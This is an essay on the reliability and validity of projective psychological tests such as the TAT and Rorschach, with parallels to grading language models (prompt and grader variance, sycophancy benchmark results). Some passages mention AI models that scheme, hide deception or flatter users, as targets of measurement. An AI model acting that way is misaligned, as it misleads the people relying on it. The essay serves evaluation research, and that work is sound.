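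Eight of the 17 papers left it unclear whether their ICC was for one coder or for the average of several, which is usually higher. The published figures also come from coders already selected for agreement, because researchers usually require coders to reach at least 85% agreement with expert codes on practice stories before they start on new ones.

Even good coders can disagree about where one motive ends and another begins. A sentence in one of the supplement's stories describes John F. Kennedy in an "oratorical duel" with his rival for the presidency. Of three coders, one marked the sentence for power only, one for achievement only, and one for both. A presidential debate is both a contest and a bid for power, so coders would need a rule for how to score it.

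Loevinger's sentence-completion test is easier to score because its manual gives sample completions, which leave scorers little to work out from theory. The manual also has exercises for scorers to train themselves. Researchers have generally reported high agreement among scorers. Lilienfeld and colleagues, who have a low opinion of the lesser-known projective techniques, name this test as a possible exception, though they note that few practitioners use it.

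### Agreement in ordinary practice

All of these figures depend on scorers who follow a manual, which most clinicians don't do with the TAT. Lilienfeld and colleagues cite a survey of psychologists working in juvenile and family courts in which only 3% used a standardised scoring system for it. The others presumably relied on their impressions of the stories. Motive coders and these clinicians share little more than a set of pictures, so the coders' high agreement is not evidence that the clinicians would agree with one another.

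Clinicians who do use a manual may apply it less carefully than researchers. Wood and colleagues distinguish a test's ideal reliability, which experts achieve under the best conditions, from its field reliability, which practitioners achieve under the usual time pressure. They compare this to DNA testing, which was reliable when well-equipped scientists did it but could be unreliable in some commercial laboratories. A language-model grader could also be less reliable in use than in testing if a developer checks it on tidy transcripts and then uses it on messier ones.

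Early evidence on field reliability was discouraging. In 1988 Exner published the results of scoring quizzes taken by more than 300 graduates of his own training workshops. Error rates ranged from about 15% for determinants to about 27% for "special scores", which include signs of disordered thinking. Exner called the results "disconcerting" and warned that interpretations based on such scoring would be misleading and sometimes totally wrong. Later editions of his manual didn't discuss the quiz results.

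A simulation by Meyer and colleagues helps show how much errors like these would affect agreement. They replaced the codes for 30% of the answers in 57 records with random wrong ones. The average kappa between the original and altered codes fell to 0.66 for single answers, but the median ICC for each person's totals was still 0.82, because random errors partly cancel out when a scorer adds up the codes. For example, if one scorer codes three answers as mainly about form and three as mainly about colour, and another does the reverse, they disagree on all six answers but report the same totals.

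The simulation probably overestimates how well real scorers agree. It compared altered codes with the originals, whereas in practice both scorers make mistakes. Real mistakes also tend to be in one direction, because people misunderstand a rule or forget a code. One patient in the student sample gave eight sexual answers. Both scorers coded all eight as sexual, but one always added a second code for part of a human body and the other always added one for anatomy. That one record lowered the ICC for anatomy from 0.86 to 0.61.

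The best evidence on field reliability comes from 69 records that clinicians at the Austen Riggs Center, a psychiatric hospital in Massachusetts, scored for their own patients in daily practice, not for a study. Two researchers later rescored the records, and the median ICC was 0.95. This shows that busy clinicians can score reliably, but not that they usually do, because all the records came from one hospital and both researchers were based there.

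The result for the 95 clinicians is weaker evidence than it looks. Exner's organisation had posted 350 copies of records to 300 people who had attended its training. Meyer and colleagues' counts imply that at most 123 came back. People who were unsure of their scoring may well have been less likely to reply.

Agreement studies normally give both scorers the same written record, so they also miss differences in how examiners test people and record their answers. Wood and colleagues cite older research in which the examiner's manner affected what people saw in the blots. They add that nobody had studied whether clinicians write answers down word for word, as Exner's rules require. Two examiners who tested the same person separately might therefore differ more than any of these coefficients suggest.

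### What made scorers agree

Scorers agree most easily when a code requires little inference. The kappas that Meyer and colleagues report for single answers show this well.

| What the scorer decides | Students | Experienced scorers |
|---|---|---|
| The answer uses the whole blot | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| The answer contains an animal | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Colour played some part in the answer | 0.89 | 0.97 |
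| Colour played a part, but form mattered more | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Form played a part, but colour mattered more | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| The answer gives something a mildly incongruous feature | 0.35 | 0.73 |

Students could tell whether colour had influenced an answer, but they had much more trouble deciding whether it had mattered more than form. That judgement depends on how the person explained the answer during the inquiry.

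Experience appears to make up for much of this difficulty. Using the same rules, experienced scorers had an average kappa of 0.91, compared with 0.69 for the students. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups scored different records, and the student set included a research assistant who was just learning the system and 24 records that had served as training material. Still, the gap is large, and it was largest for the codes that require judgement. Meyer and colleagues insist that good reliability figures for the system don't mean that everyone who uses it scores reliably.

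The effect of clearer rules is harder to isolate. Viglione and colleagues report that early agreement was fairly low on a Rorschach scale for how a person sees relationships. After the scoring guidelines improved, a meta-analysis found an ICC of 0.94. But the early study used percent agreement, so the statistic changed along with the rules. Some evidence also suggests that new rules lower agreement at first. The 95 clinicians scored the records soon after Exner had revised several codes, and some of those codes were among the ones they agreed on least. The ICC for one type of shading was 0.35. However, the 19 records differed very little in how often this shading occurred, which lowers an ICC even when scorers are careful.

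Scorers who trained together may also agree because they share habits that aren't in the manual. Viglione and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their two students, who worked in the same laboratory under one of the system's developers. The Brazilian study tests the written rules better because its seven second scorers had trained at different sites. They still reached a mean ICC of 0.89 with the primary coding.

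## If scorers agree, is the resulting score reliable?

When two trained scorers agree, a third would probably give the same text the same codes. Their agreement doesn't show whether the person would write a similar text next week, or about a different picture, and the score's reliability depends on both.

One well-known measure had high agreement between scorers but low reliability. In 1953 David McClelland and his co-authors published rules for scoring the need for achievement in stories about TAT-style pictures. Lilienfeld and colleagues put scorer agreement at 0.80 to 0.90. But Entwisle reviewed the published studies in the early 1970s and found that internal consistency rarely exceeded 0.30 to 0.40. Scores from sessions several weeks apart correlated at about 0.30.

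The usual measure of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. For a test with n items it is

alpha = n/(n − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here the items are the pictures. If people who score high on one picture also score high on the others, the total score varies far more than the scores on separate pictures, and alpha approaches 1. If scores on different pictures are unrelated, alpha is 0. If a high score on one picture tends to go with a low score on another, alpha is negative, with no lower limit.

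Taken at face value, an alpha of 0.35 means that the score can't correlate above 0.59 with anything else, however well the scorers agree.

### Writing the story twice

David Winter and Abigail Stewart thought the poor retest correlations were an artefact, because people who see the same picture again may feel they ought to invent something new. In 1977 they retested undergraduates on the need for power, telling some to write stories as similar as possible to their earlier ones and others to write different ones. The retest correlation was 0.61 in the first group and 0.27 in the second.

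Kraiger, Hakel and Cornelius repeated the experiment in 1984 and found the opposite pattern. The retest correlation was 0.38 for people instructed to write similar stories and 0.52 for those instructed to write new ones. It was 0.02 for a group given neither instruction, which is the condition closest to an ordinary retest. Lilienfeld and colleagues call this last result disturbing. The original result is also ambiguous, because people who try to reproduce a story may be showing that they remember it rather than that their motive is stable.

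Entwisle's review offers some indirect support for Winter and Stewart. *Measuring the Reliability of Picture Story Exercises like the TAT* (Gruber and Kreuzpointner, 2013) reports that the correlations Entwisle found were mostly above 0.50 when the second session used an equivalent set of pictures, so that nobody had an old story to avoid repeating.

Later evidence on retesting is also more favourable to the test. According to Gruber and Kreuzpointner's summary, a 2007 meta-analysis by Schultheiss and Pang found average retest correlations of 0.71 after a day, 0.60 after a week and 0.25 after ten years. Schultheiss, Liening and Schad (2008), in *The reliability of a Picture Story Exercise measure of implicit motives*, also report its averages of 0.52 after a month and 0.37 after a year. In their own study, 90 students wrote stories about the same eight pictures twice, two weeks apart. The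 retest correlations were 0.61 for affiliation, 0.39 for power and 0.37 for achievement. Agreement between scorers was 0.70 to 0.86, and alpha ranged from −0.02 to 0.43.

So Entwisle's 0.30 was probably too low as a general figure, although achievement, the motive she reviewed, still did poorly. Later work has also found low alphas, which is puzzling because a person's total score seems to be more stable across weeks than their scores are from one picture to the next within an hour.

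Retesting is easier with language models than with people. A model that starts a new conversation normally has no record of the last one, so evaluators can run the same prompt a hundred times without the model avoiding or copying its earlier answers.

### Do motives subside once expressed?

John Atkinson, one of McClelland's co-authors, noticed that achievement scores tended to zigzag from one story to the next, and he thought this explained the low alphas. In his view, writing an achievement story partly satisfies the need for achievement, much as a meal satisfies hunger, so the next story contains less achievement imagery. By the story after that, the need has built up again. If so, a strong and perfectly stable motive would produce uneven scores, and the unevenness would count as error in alpha. Atkinson and David Birch turned the idea into a mathematical theory in 1970, and computer simulations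 based on it produced valid total scores with very low or negative alphas.

Simulated people follow the theory by design, so the simulation showed only that the explanation was possible. In 1982 Reuman tested the explanation on 61 male students. Among those whose scores varied a lot between stories, alpha was −1.23, yet their achievement scores correlated 0.62 with how many arithmetic problems they attempted. Among those whose scores varied little, alpha was 0.42 and the correlation was 0.20. Classical test theory predicts a higher correlation in the group with the higher alpha.

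The result is striking but tentative. Selecting people whose scores fluctuate lowers alpha almost automatically, so the −1.23 is not a finding in itself. If Reuman divided the students evenly, each group had about 30 men, and the difference between the two correlations falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Schultheiss and colleagues reject Atkinson's explanation for two further reasons. First, it assumes that the pictures appeal equally to each person's motive, but the only evidence for this was that the pictures produced similar average scores. Shops may sell equal amounts of vanilla and chocolate ice cream even if hardly any customer likes both equally. Second, the explanation assumes that expressing a motive weakens it, but a small reward can strengthen a motive, as when eating one salted peanut makes a person want more.

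Tuerlinckx, De Boeck and Lens (2002) tested Atkinson's theory more directly in *Measuring Needs With the Thematic Apperception Test*. They turned three theories of how people respond to the cards into item response models, which predict the probability of a given response from the person and the item. In one of the three, achievement imagery in one story changed the chance of achievement imagery in the next. That model should have fitted best if Atkinson was right, but it didn't, and the researchers found no sign of such an effect. In the best-fitting model, some responses depended on the person's need for achievement and on the picture, while others were unrelated to that need.

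*A dynamic Thurstonian item response theory of motive expression* (Lang, 2014) revived the idea in a different form. In Lang's model, several motives compete to shape each story, and a motive weakens after it has been expressed. Lang fitted the model to archival data from the 1950s and used the estimates to simulate new respondents. The reliability of the simulated motive scores averaged 0.74, while their alphas were similar to those in the real data.

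Lang's result shows that a test with a low alpha may still be reliable, because alpha can be very inaccurate when one response affects the next. It doesn't show that real people's responses affect each other this way. The 0.74 also applies to motive scores within Lang's model, whereas researchers usually just count the imagery.

Schultheiss and colleagues prefer an explanation without any ebb and flow. It comes from a study of children at a summer camp, where one child regularly became aggressive when other children approached but rarely when an adult told him off, and another child did the reverse. Each child behaved consistently within a situation but not across situations. Similarly, one person may have learned to see a laboratory as a place for achievement, and another person a trapeze. If so, each person's pattern of high and low scores across the pictures should recur at the second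 session. It did, but only modestly, with average correlations between the two patterns of 0.21 to 0.40.

This explanation solves the puzzle about retests, since the same pictures bring out the same reactions. But it also means a person's total depends on which pictures the researcher chose. The correlation between two sessions with the same eight pictures can't measure how much the total would change with eight different pictures.

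Coders of achievement stories look for several categories of imagery. Gruber and Kreuzpointner propose calculating alpha with these categories, rather than the pictures, as the items. This gives much higher values. In an example they constructed with seven people, three pictures and three categories, alpha is −0.48 across pictures and 0.95 across categories. Yet three of the seven people score the maximum on two pictures and zero on the third. The high alpha shows that the categories tend to occur together, but it isn't evidence that a person would get a similar score on a new picture, which is what most users of the test need to know.

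Phebe Cramer, a defender of the TAT, argues that internal consistency is the wrong standard because the cards were never meant to be interchangeable measures of one trait. Lilienfeld and colleagues reply that this undermines the reason for adding up the cards' scores, because a total makes sense only if each card is a fallible indicator of the same thing.

Evaluators of language models can use few of these defences. If each prompt starts a new conversation, the answer to one can't satisfy or exhaust anything that affects the answer to the next. Any variation in a model's scores from prompt to prompt must then come from the prompts themselves or from chance.

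### How many cards would be enough?

If low consistency is due to ordinary error, a longer test will reduce it. Suppose that a researcher makes a test k times as long with equally good items. The true parts of the score all point the same way, so their variance grows by k². The errors are independent and partly cancel out, so their variance grows only by k. If the original reliability is r, the new reliability is therefore

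k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. Four cards with an alpha of 0.35 can serve as an example. Doubling the test to eight cards gives 2 × 0.35 / 1.35, or 0.52. To reach 0.80, the test has to be longer by a factor of

k = 0.80 × (1 − 0.35) / (0.35 × (1 − 0.80)) = 7.4

which means about 30 cards.

The whole TAT has 31 cards. At roughly five minutes a story, 30 cards would take two and a half hours, and McClelland thought that people tired after about six pictures. The formula assumes that the thirtieth story is as informative as the first, which is unlikely when the writer is tired. Lengthening the test suits language models much better because they don't tire and extra prompts are inexpensive.

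### Models, prompts and graders

Spearman-Brown deals with one kind of error at a time, while generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, deals with several at once. Each source of variation in the design, such as prompts or graders, is called a facet. Researchers estimate how much variance each facet contributes, then use those estimates to predict the reliability of designs they haven't tried.

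Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the formula for a design in which every model answers every prompt and every grader scores every answer:

relative reliability = M / (M + MP/p + MG/g + R/(p × g))

There are p prompts and g graders. M is the variance between the models' long-run averages, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. MP is the model-by-prompt variance, which is large if different models do badly on different prompts. MG is the model-by-grader variance, which is large if graders favour different models. R is the remaining variance.

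The formula leaves out prompt difficulty and grader severity (overall harshness) because, like the consistency ICC, it only concerns how the models compare with one another.

Suppose a property depends heavily on the prompt, with invented values of 1 for M, 4 for MP, 0.25 for MG and 2 for R. Using ten prompts with five graders takes 50 gradings per model, as does using fifty prompts with one grader. The first design has an error of 4/10 + 0.25/5 + 2/50 = 0.49 and a reliability of 1/1.49 ≈ 0.67. The second has an error of 4/50 + 0.25 + 2/50 = 0.37 and a reliability of 1/1.37 ≈ 0.73.

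| Prompts | Graders | Gradings per model | Relative reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.73 |
| 25 | 2 | 50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 0.88 |

Even fifty graders on ten prompts give a less reliable score than one grader on fifty prompts, because most of the error comes from the choice of prompts, and adding graders doesn't reduce that error. A second grader is still important. With only one, reliability can't exceed 1/1.25, or 0.80, however many prompts there are, because that grader's preferences for particular models never average out. For 50 gradings, the best design here is 25 prompts and two graders.

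An agreement study would make the same evaluation look much more reliable. If two graders score the models' answers to a single prompt, any peculiarity of that prompt affects both graders' scores alike, so the model-by-prompt variance counts as real differences between models. Their scores would correlate at (1 + 4) / (1 + 4 + 0.25 + 2), or 0.69. But one grader's score on one prompt has a reliability of 1/7.25, or 0.14, as a measure of how the models compare across prompts in general.

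Some of the model-by-prompt variance may be luck. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that the same model often gives different answers to the same prompt on different runs. If each model answers each prompt only once, this luck ends up in MP, and extra graders will all score the same lucky or unlucky answer. The evaluator has to collect several answers per prompt to measure it. (Running the grader again on the same answer measures only the grader's own self-consistency.)

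### The same calculation with exam essays

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) measured the reliability of human and language-model raters in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*. Thirty students of Chinese each wrote two stories about picture sequences and two replies to emails, using tasks from an American school exam. Two trained human raters and seven language models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.0, scored all 120 texts on a scale from 0 to 6.

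The researchers calculated reliability for one rater and one prompt in two ways. The first treats the prompt as fixed, as an ordinary agreement study does. The second counts the choice of prompt as a source of error.

| Raters and task | Same prompt | Across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, stories | 0.750 | 0.566 |
| Humans, emails | 0.850 | 0.535 |
| Language models, stories | 0.540 | 0.392 |
| Language models, emails | 0.651 | 0.289 |

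Both groups of raters agreed better on the emails than on the stories, but the email scores were less reliable. This is because students who did well on one email often did less well on the other, and the raters agreed about these differences. When the language models scored the emails, the variance was 0.345 between students, 0.433 for students by prompts, 0.021 for students by raters, and 0.396 for the remainder. With the prompt fixed, the first two both count as real differences, so the coefficient is 0.778/1.195, or 0.651. Across prompts, only the first counts, so the coefficient is 0.345/1.195, or 0.289.

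With two raters and two prompts of each type, overall reliability was 0.81 for humans and 0.71 for language models. A single human rater would have needed at least four prompts of each type to reach 0.80. Adding a second rater improved reliability, but adding a third improved it little further.

The estimates are rough because they come from 30 students and two prompts per type, and newer models may well grade more consistently than the ones tested. But better graders are less likely to eliminate the drop from the first column to the second. Much of that drop comes from the students, so it was large for trained human graders too.

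### When there is only one grader

A developer who uses a single grader can't estimate the model-by-grader variance. In the invented case, fifty prompts and one grader had a reliability of 0.73. If the developer calculated alpha across the prompts, the grader's preferences for particular models would count as real differences between models, and alpha would be about 1.25/1.37, or 0.91.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examines the related mistake of treating internal consistency as a measure of the grader. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and each answer contained a random selection of them, so the correct verdict on every claim was known in advance. Zhu replaced many of the missing claims with decoys, which were sentences on the same subject that made a different claim.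 Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked each claim as present or absent, and its output was usable for 180 answers.

Zhu calculated KR-20, the version of Cronbach's alpha for yes/no items. It was 0.5223 on the grader's verdicts and 0.5231 on the error-free labels. Someone who read 0.52 as the grader's reliability would have rated a perfect grader just as poorly. The value is low mainly because Zhu chose the claims in each answer at random, so the presence of one claim does little to predict the presence of another.

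The near-identical values are partly a coincidence. The grader got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, and if those errors had been scattered at random, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470. But the errors tended to occur together in the same answers, which made KR-20 higher than that. The sample is also small, with only 13 questions left after the exclusions, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.073 to 0.074. Zhu therefore concludes only that KR-20 can't isolate a grader's errors, not that those errors leave it unchanged.

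In Zhu's simulations, with the error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. A grader with a 10% error rate and one with a 20% error rate got almost the same coefficient, 0.451 and 0.457, when the second marked a more varied set of answers.

Any reliability coefficient depends on how much the subjects being scored differ from one another. If a developer tests five models that are almost equally honest, reliability will be low even if the grading is excellent. If the developer adds one very dishonest model, reliability will rise even though the grading is no better.

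Zhu advises researchers to report how varied the responses were and, if they have gold labels, the coefficient for those labels alongside the coefficient for the grader's scores. The grader's two error rates are even more informative. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the missing claims but rejected only 0.1% of the claims that were present, so it was too lenient. Researchers could not have detected this from KR-20. Those without gold labels can reword the grader's instructions and measure how much the scores change, though Zhu only describes this experiment and does not run it.

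### Changing the form of the question

A developer who uses only one prompt format also can't see how format affects the scores. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Measured safety changed by about 5 to 20 percentage points. On questions about social bias, the share of safe answers rose from 94.3% in multiple-choice form to 99.2% in open-ended form. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 79.3% to 85.0%. The largest change was in sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, where the share of answers that avoided it rose from 33.7% to 53.3%.

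A program scored the multiple-choice answers, while a language model graded the open-ended ones. The score gaps between formats therefore reflect both the format and the scoring method, and Gringras doesn't claim that the models became safer. For anyone who uses such scores, the cause of the gaps matters less than how widely they varied between models.

| Model | Avoided sycophancy, multiple choice | Avoided sycophancy, open-ended |
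|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% |

GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model in one format, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic in the other. If every model's score had risen by 20 points, the ranking would have stayed the same. The tests used only 70 sycophancy questions, but Claude Opus 4.6's score changed by 30 points more than GPT-5.2's.

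Gringras also applied generalizability theory to an overall safety score that combined four benchmarks (bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusals). Each benchmark was run in four software set-ups, such as one that splits a question among several copies of the model. The score's reliability was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88. Model-by-benchmark variance made up about 59% of the total variance. Using twelve benchmarks and eight set-ups would raise the estimated reliability only to 0.51.

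With five models, the interval is too wide to say whether the overall score is useless or quite good, and Gringras concludes that nobody should use it to decide whether to release a model. The low estimate isn't very surprising, because we have little reason to expect the model that flatters users least to also be the one that refuses least often without cause. A developer could defend the score as Cramer defended the TAT, by saying that the parts were never meant to measure the same thing. But the reply to Cramer would apply here too, and the developer would do better to report four separate scores.

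## Do projective scores measure what their labels say?

In 1996 Scott Lilienfeld and two co-authors scored TAT stories for "future time perspective", roughly how far ahead a person's thinking extends. The scorers agreed perfectly (ICC = 1.00), but the score had negligible correlations with a long list of measures of personality and mental disorder, and with other measures of future time perspective. Lilienfeld and colleagues report these results in their review of projective techniques. Inconsistent scoring can't explain the weak correlations. The stories may have been too unstable to predict anything, or the score may have been stable but had little to do with how people think about the future.

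### Construct validity

An employer who gives applicants a typing test can later check the scores against how well they type at work. Nobody can check a score for latent hostility this way, because no single observable thing counts as latent hostility. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out how to validate such a test. The idea of construct validity came from an American Psychological Association committee that was drafting standards for tests, where a subcommittee first formulated it while working out how the standards would apply to projective techniques.

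Cronbach and Meehl call the hidden attribute a construct. It gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of laws that link it to other constructs and, at some points, to what people can observe. Anyone who claims that a test measures the construct is therefore predicting how the test's scores will relate to the rest of the network. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct.

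In their main example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure ambition, since ambitious students might sweat too. If it measures anxiety, high scorers should also seem tense to people who live with them, and painful electric shocks should impair their thinking more. Both predictions hold in the example, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.55. If the test measures ambition, it should correlate with students' career aims, but it doesn't. Together these results make anxiety the better interpretation, though no single correlation would be enough.

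The outside measures used to check a test can also be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as "rigid", partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. If a test disagrees with that rating, the rating may be wrong, or the theory of the construct may be. A test's defenders can appeal to either explanation, but Cronbach and Meehl argue that they can't keep claiming the test reflects the construct if negative results recur.

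They also want researchers to estimate how valid a test is, not just declare it valid. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which is not part of creativity as the researchers define it. Then at least 16% (0.40²) of the test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a practical problem that calls for creativity, at least 36% (0.60²) of the variance is probably relevant, so the true share is probably between 36% and 84%. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers have followed this advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

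### Three requirements

Lilienfeld and colleagues call a projective index "empirically supported" if several rigorous studies by independent research groups have found that it relates consistently to a specific symptom, disorder, behaviour or trait. They require independent groups because a group that administers or scores a test wrongly may repeat the mistake in every study it runs.

Many findings fail at this last step. In 1994 a clinician named Drachnik reviewed 15 years of children's drawings and found protruding tongues in the drawings of 14 of 43 sexually abused children, but only 2 of 194 other children. Drachnik wondered whether the children were unconsciously communicating the abuse. The difference was very large, with a d of 1.44 (d is the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations). But two other studies, which compared abused and non-abused children at mental health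 clinics, found d values of 0.09 and 0.08.

Published studies also make projective tests look better than they are. Lilienfeld and colleagues gathered studies that used these tests to detect child sexual abuse, and the average effect size (d) was 0.51 in the published studies and 0.24 in the unpublished ones.

### Wishes and inhibitions

A timid person can write stories about heroes. Loevinger called this the "Walter Mitty" effect, after the meek daydreamer in James Thurber's short story. Someone whose TAT stories are full of achievement may strive to achieve things or may only fantasise about doing so. A 1954 study of 29 delinquent boys found that those who told more aggressive stories also behaved more aggressively, but two studies soon afterwards failed to replicate the result. Likewise, a language model that writes a transcript full of scheming may be inclined to scheme or may only be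 writing about it.

Some proponents of the TAT also make the opposite allowance, that people can score low on a trait because they are repressing it. Lilienfeld and colleagues call this the inhibition effect. With both explanations available, no result can count against the test. If an aggressive person tells aggressive stories, the test worked. If a gentle person tells them, proponents can say that person is daydreaming or too frightened to act on real aggression. If an aggressive person tells gentle stories, they can say that person is repressing the aggression.

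Any of these explanations could be true of a particular person, but clinicians choose between them after they know how the person behaves. To make inhibition a scientific claim, they would have to measure it separately and predict whose scores it will lower. Hammer, who defended figure drawings, similarly argued that disturbed people may draw figures that are either too large or too small. If so, patients' drawings should vary in size more than other people's, but Lilienfeld and colleagues knew of no systematic attempt to test this. When a model is graded for deception, and a low score could mean either honesty or well-hidden deception, we should likewise ask what result would count against the score.

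### Talkative respondents

Under Exner's rules, people could choose how many answers to give to the inkblots, within limits. Someone who gives 28 answers has twice as many chances to mention something morbid or aggressive as someone who gives 14. Suppose each answer has a 5% chance of being aggressive, whoever gives it, and a clinician treats two or more aggressive answers as a warning sign. The person with 14 answers has a 15% chance of showing the sign, and the person with 28 has a 41% chance.

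Some of Exner's indexes adjust for the number of answers, but many don't. In a 1993 study of psychiatric patients, Gregory Meyer, who defends the Rorschach, found that the number of answers correlated with several indexes of disorder, from 0.25 for the Suicide Constellation to 0.60 for the Hypervigilance Index. A correlation of 0.60 means that the number of answers accounts for 36% of the variance in the Hypervigilance Index.

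A correlation like this doesn't prove that the index is wrong, because more disturbed patients might give more answers. But the number of answers also rises with intelligence and differs between cultural and educational groups, so some people probably look ill on the Rorschach because they are articulate. The TAT may have the same problem. In a non-clinical sample, raters judged stories more pathological when the people telling them had larger vocabularies, with a correlation of 0.36.

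Psychologists have had a way to fix the number of answers since the 1960s, when Wayne Holtzman and his colleagues published a test with 45 inkblots and exactly one answer to each. Clinicians largely ignored it. Meyer later proposed two answers per card for the original Rorschach blots, but this also got little response at the time. An editor of the field's main journal wrote in 1992 that limiting answers would require new norms and new evidence of validity, with little to gain. R-PAS, the successor system, asks for two or three answers per card. Anyone using a language-model grader would want to know whether a model that wrote half as much would get a better safety score for the same conduct.

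Artistic skill causes a similar problem with figure drawings. In one study, psychologists tried to pick out the drawings by people with schizophrenia. They did no better than chance, and they tended to choose the badly drawn ones.

### Norms that made healthy people look ill

A clinician learns little from a raw Rorschach score without norms, the scores of ordinary people. Exner's system won much of its reputation by providing them. In 1999 Shaffer, Erdberg and Haroian gave the test to 123 Californian adults who were not patients, and about one in six scored in the pathological range on the Schizophrenia Index. *Roots of the Rorschach controversy* (Garb, Wood and colleagues, 2005) recounts that Exner had described the sample behind his norms as 700 adults, then disclosed in 2001 that it contained only 479, because 221 had accidentally been counted twice.

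The clearest discrepancy is in Distorted Form, the share of answers that don't fit the shape of the blot, which interpreters treat as a sign of psychotic thinking. Exner's norms gave an average of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Garb and colleagues found 15 samples of American non-patients with this score. All 15 were above 0.07, and their overall average was 0.19, so the average non-patient scored 2.4 standard deviations above Exner's average. Meyer told the critics that an international sample of 2,125 people also averaged 0.19.

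Defenders of the test, including Stephen Hibbard in a 2003 reply to the critics, argued that Exner's sample was healthier than the general population. Garb and colleagues answer that nobody had given its members a diagnostic interview and that, according to Exner, 15% to 20% of them had sought professional help for problems such as grief or family difficulties. The sample may still have been unusually healthy, but then clinicians who compared ordinary people with it would still have found too much illness.

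Hibbard and Meyer also suggested that mental illness had become more common since Exner collected the records in the 1970s and 1980s. An increase large enough to explain the scores would have filled the hospitals, and there is little evidence that psychotic disorders surged. Garb and colleagues add that Exner's preliminary new data closely resembled the old norms. This counts against a rise in illness, but it is also a problem for the critics because it doesn't explain why Exner's samples kept differing so much from everyone else's.

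Without norms, clinicians may see illness in normal people. In a 1959 study, psychologists rated how maladjusted normal people were on a scale from 1 to 9. Their average rating was 1.6 when they read a case history and 4.8 when they read TAT stories. Similarly, a deception score of 3 out of 10 means little until the evaluator knows what an honest model would get from the same grader on the same prompts.

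### Signs that only seem to work

Many clinicians trusted these tests because they thought they had seen them work. In 1967 Loren and Jean Chapman showed how clinicians could get this impression even when drawings and symptoms were unrelated. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) describes their experiment, which used the Draw-a-Person test. The Chapmans first asked clinicians which features of a drawing went with which symptoms. Of these clinicians, 91% said that people who draw unusual eyes tend to be suspicious, and 82% linked a large or emphasised head with intelligence. Earlier studies had found no such relations.

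The Chapmans then showed drawings to students who didn't know the test. Each drawing came with two statements describing symptoms of the person who supposedly drew it, such as being suspicious of other people or worrying about how manly he was. The Chapmans had assigned the statements so that no symptom was related to any feature of the drawings. When they asked the students afterwards which features had appeared with which symptoms, the students reported the same links as the clinicians, including the one between unusual eyes and suspiciousness.

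The students had no theory of projection and no patients, so they apparently relied on common associations, such as eyes with watchfulness and heads with brains. The Chapmans showed that clinicians could have become convinced of the drawing signs through experience even if the signs were worthless. Their experiment doesn't show that the signs are invalid, but a review of validity studies from 1967 to 1982 found support for only 2 of 30 signs.

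King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, found the same effect with handwriting. Participants studied 40 handwriting samples paired with invented personality profiles. In one experiment, the researchers paired samples and profiles at random, and participants still tended to see the links that graphologists claim, such as large writing with egotism. In another, they built in correlations close to 1, so that large writing went with egotism for some participants and with modesty for others. Participants' judgements still leaned towards the graphologists' claims after King and Koehler accounted for the real correlations.

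Illusions like these can also make people agree with one another. King and Koehler cite a review in which graphologists' interpretations of handwriting correlated 0.42 with one another, and those of untrained people 0.30, although handwriting carries almost no information about personality. People who share a language share its associations, so they can make the same mistake independently. This also explains how so many psychologists in so many places could have relied on an illusory correlation for so long, which Irving Weiner and two other defenders of the Rorschach thought unlikely. Students see the illusion within one session, so it isn't surprising that it is common among psychologists.

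Training doesn't reliably make judges more accurate. In a study where judges used drawings to tell disturbed children from normal ones, practising psychologists were right 72% of the time and hospital secretaries 61%. An expert who had written two books on the test was right 47% of the time, slightly below chance. Language models learn from human text, so a grader may connect a phrase with bad intent only because the two often appear together in that text, rather than because models that use the phrase behave badly.

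### Implicit motives

The best defence of the TAT starts from its weak agreement with questionnaires. In 1992 Spangler combined 36 correlations between TAT measures of achievement motivation and questionnaires about the same motive, and the average was 0.09. Two measures of the same motive should agree far better than that.

David McClelland argued that questionnaires measure self-attributed motives, which people know about and report, while the TAT measures implicit motives, which people aren't conscious of. Someone can sincerely claim to care about achievement yet take little pleasure in doing a difficult thing well. On this theory, the two measures should hardly correlate.

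The 0.09 correlation alone is no evidence for the theory, because a worthless test would also fail to correlate with questionnaires. But unlike the inhibition effect, McClelland's distinction makes further predictions that could turn out false. Implicit motives should best predict what people do over the long run when they are free to choose, such as how far they get in their careers, while self-attributed motives should best predict behaviour in highly structured situations. Spangler tested these predictions with 105 studies.

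| Measure of achievement motivation | Average correlation with outcomes such as income | Average correlation with outcomes such as school performance |
|---|---|---|
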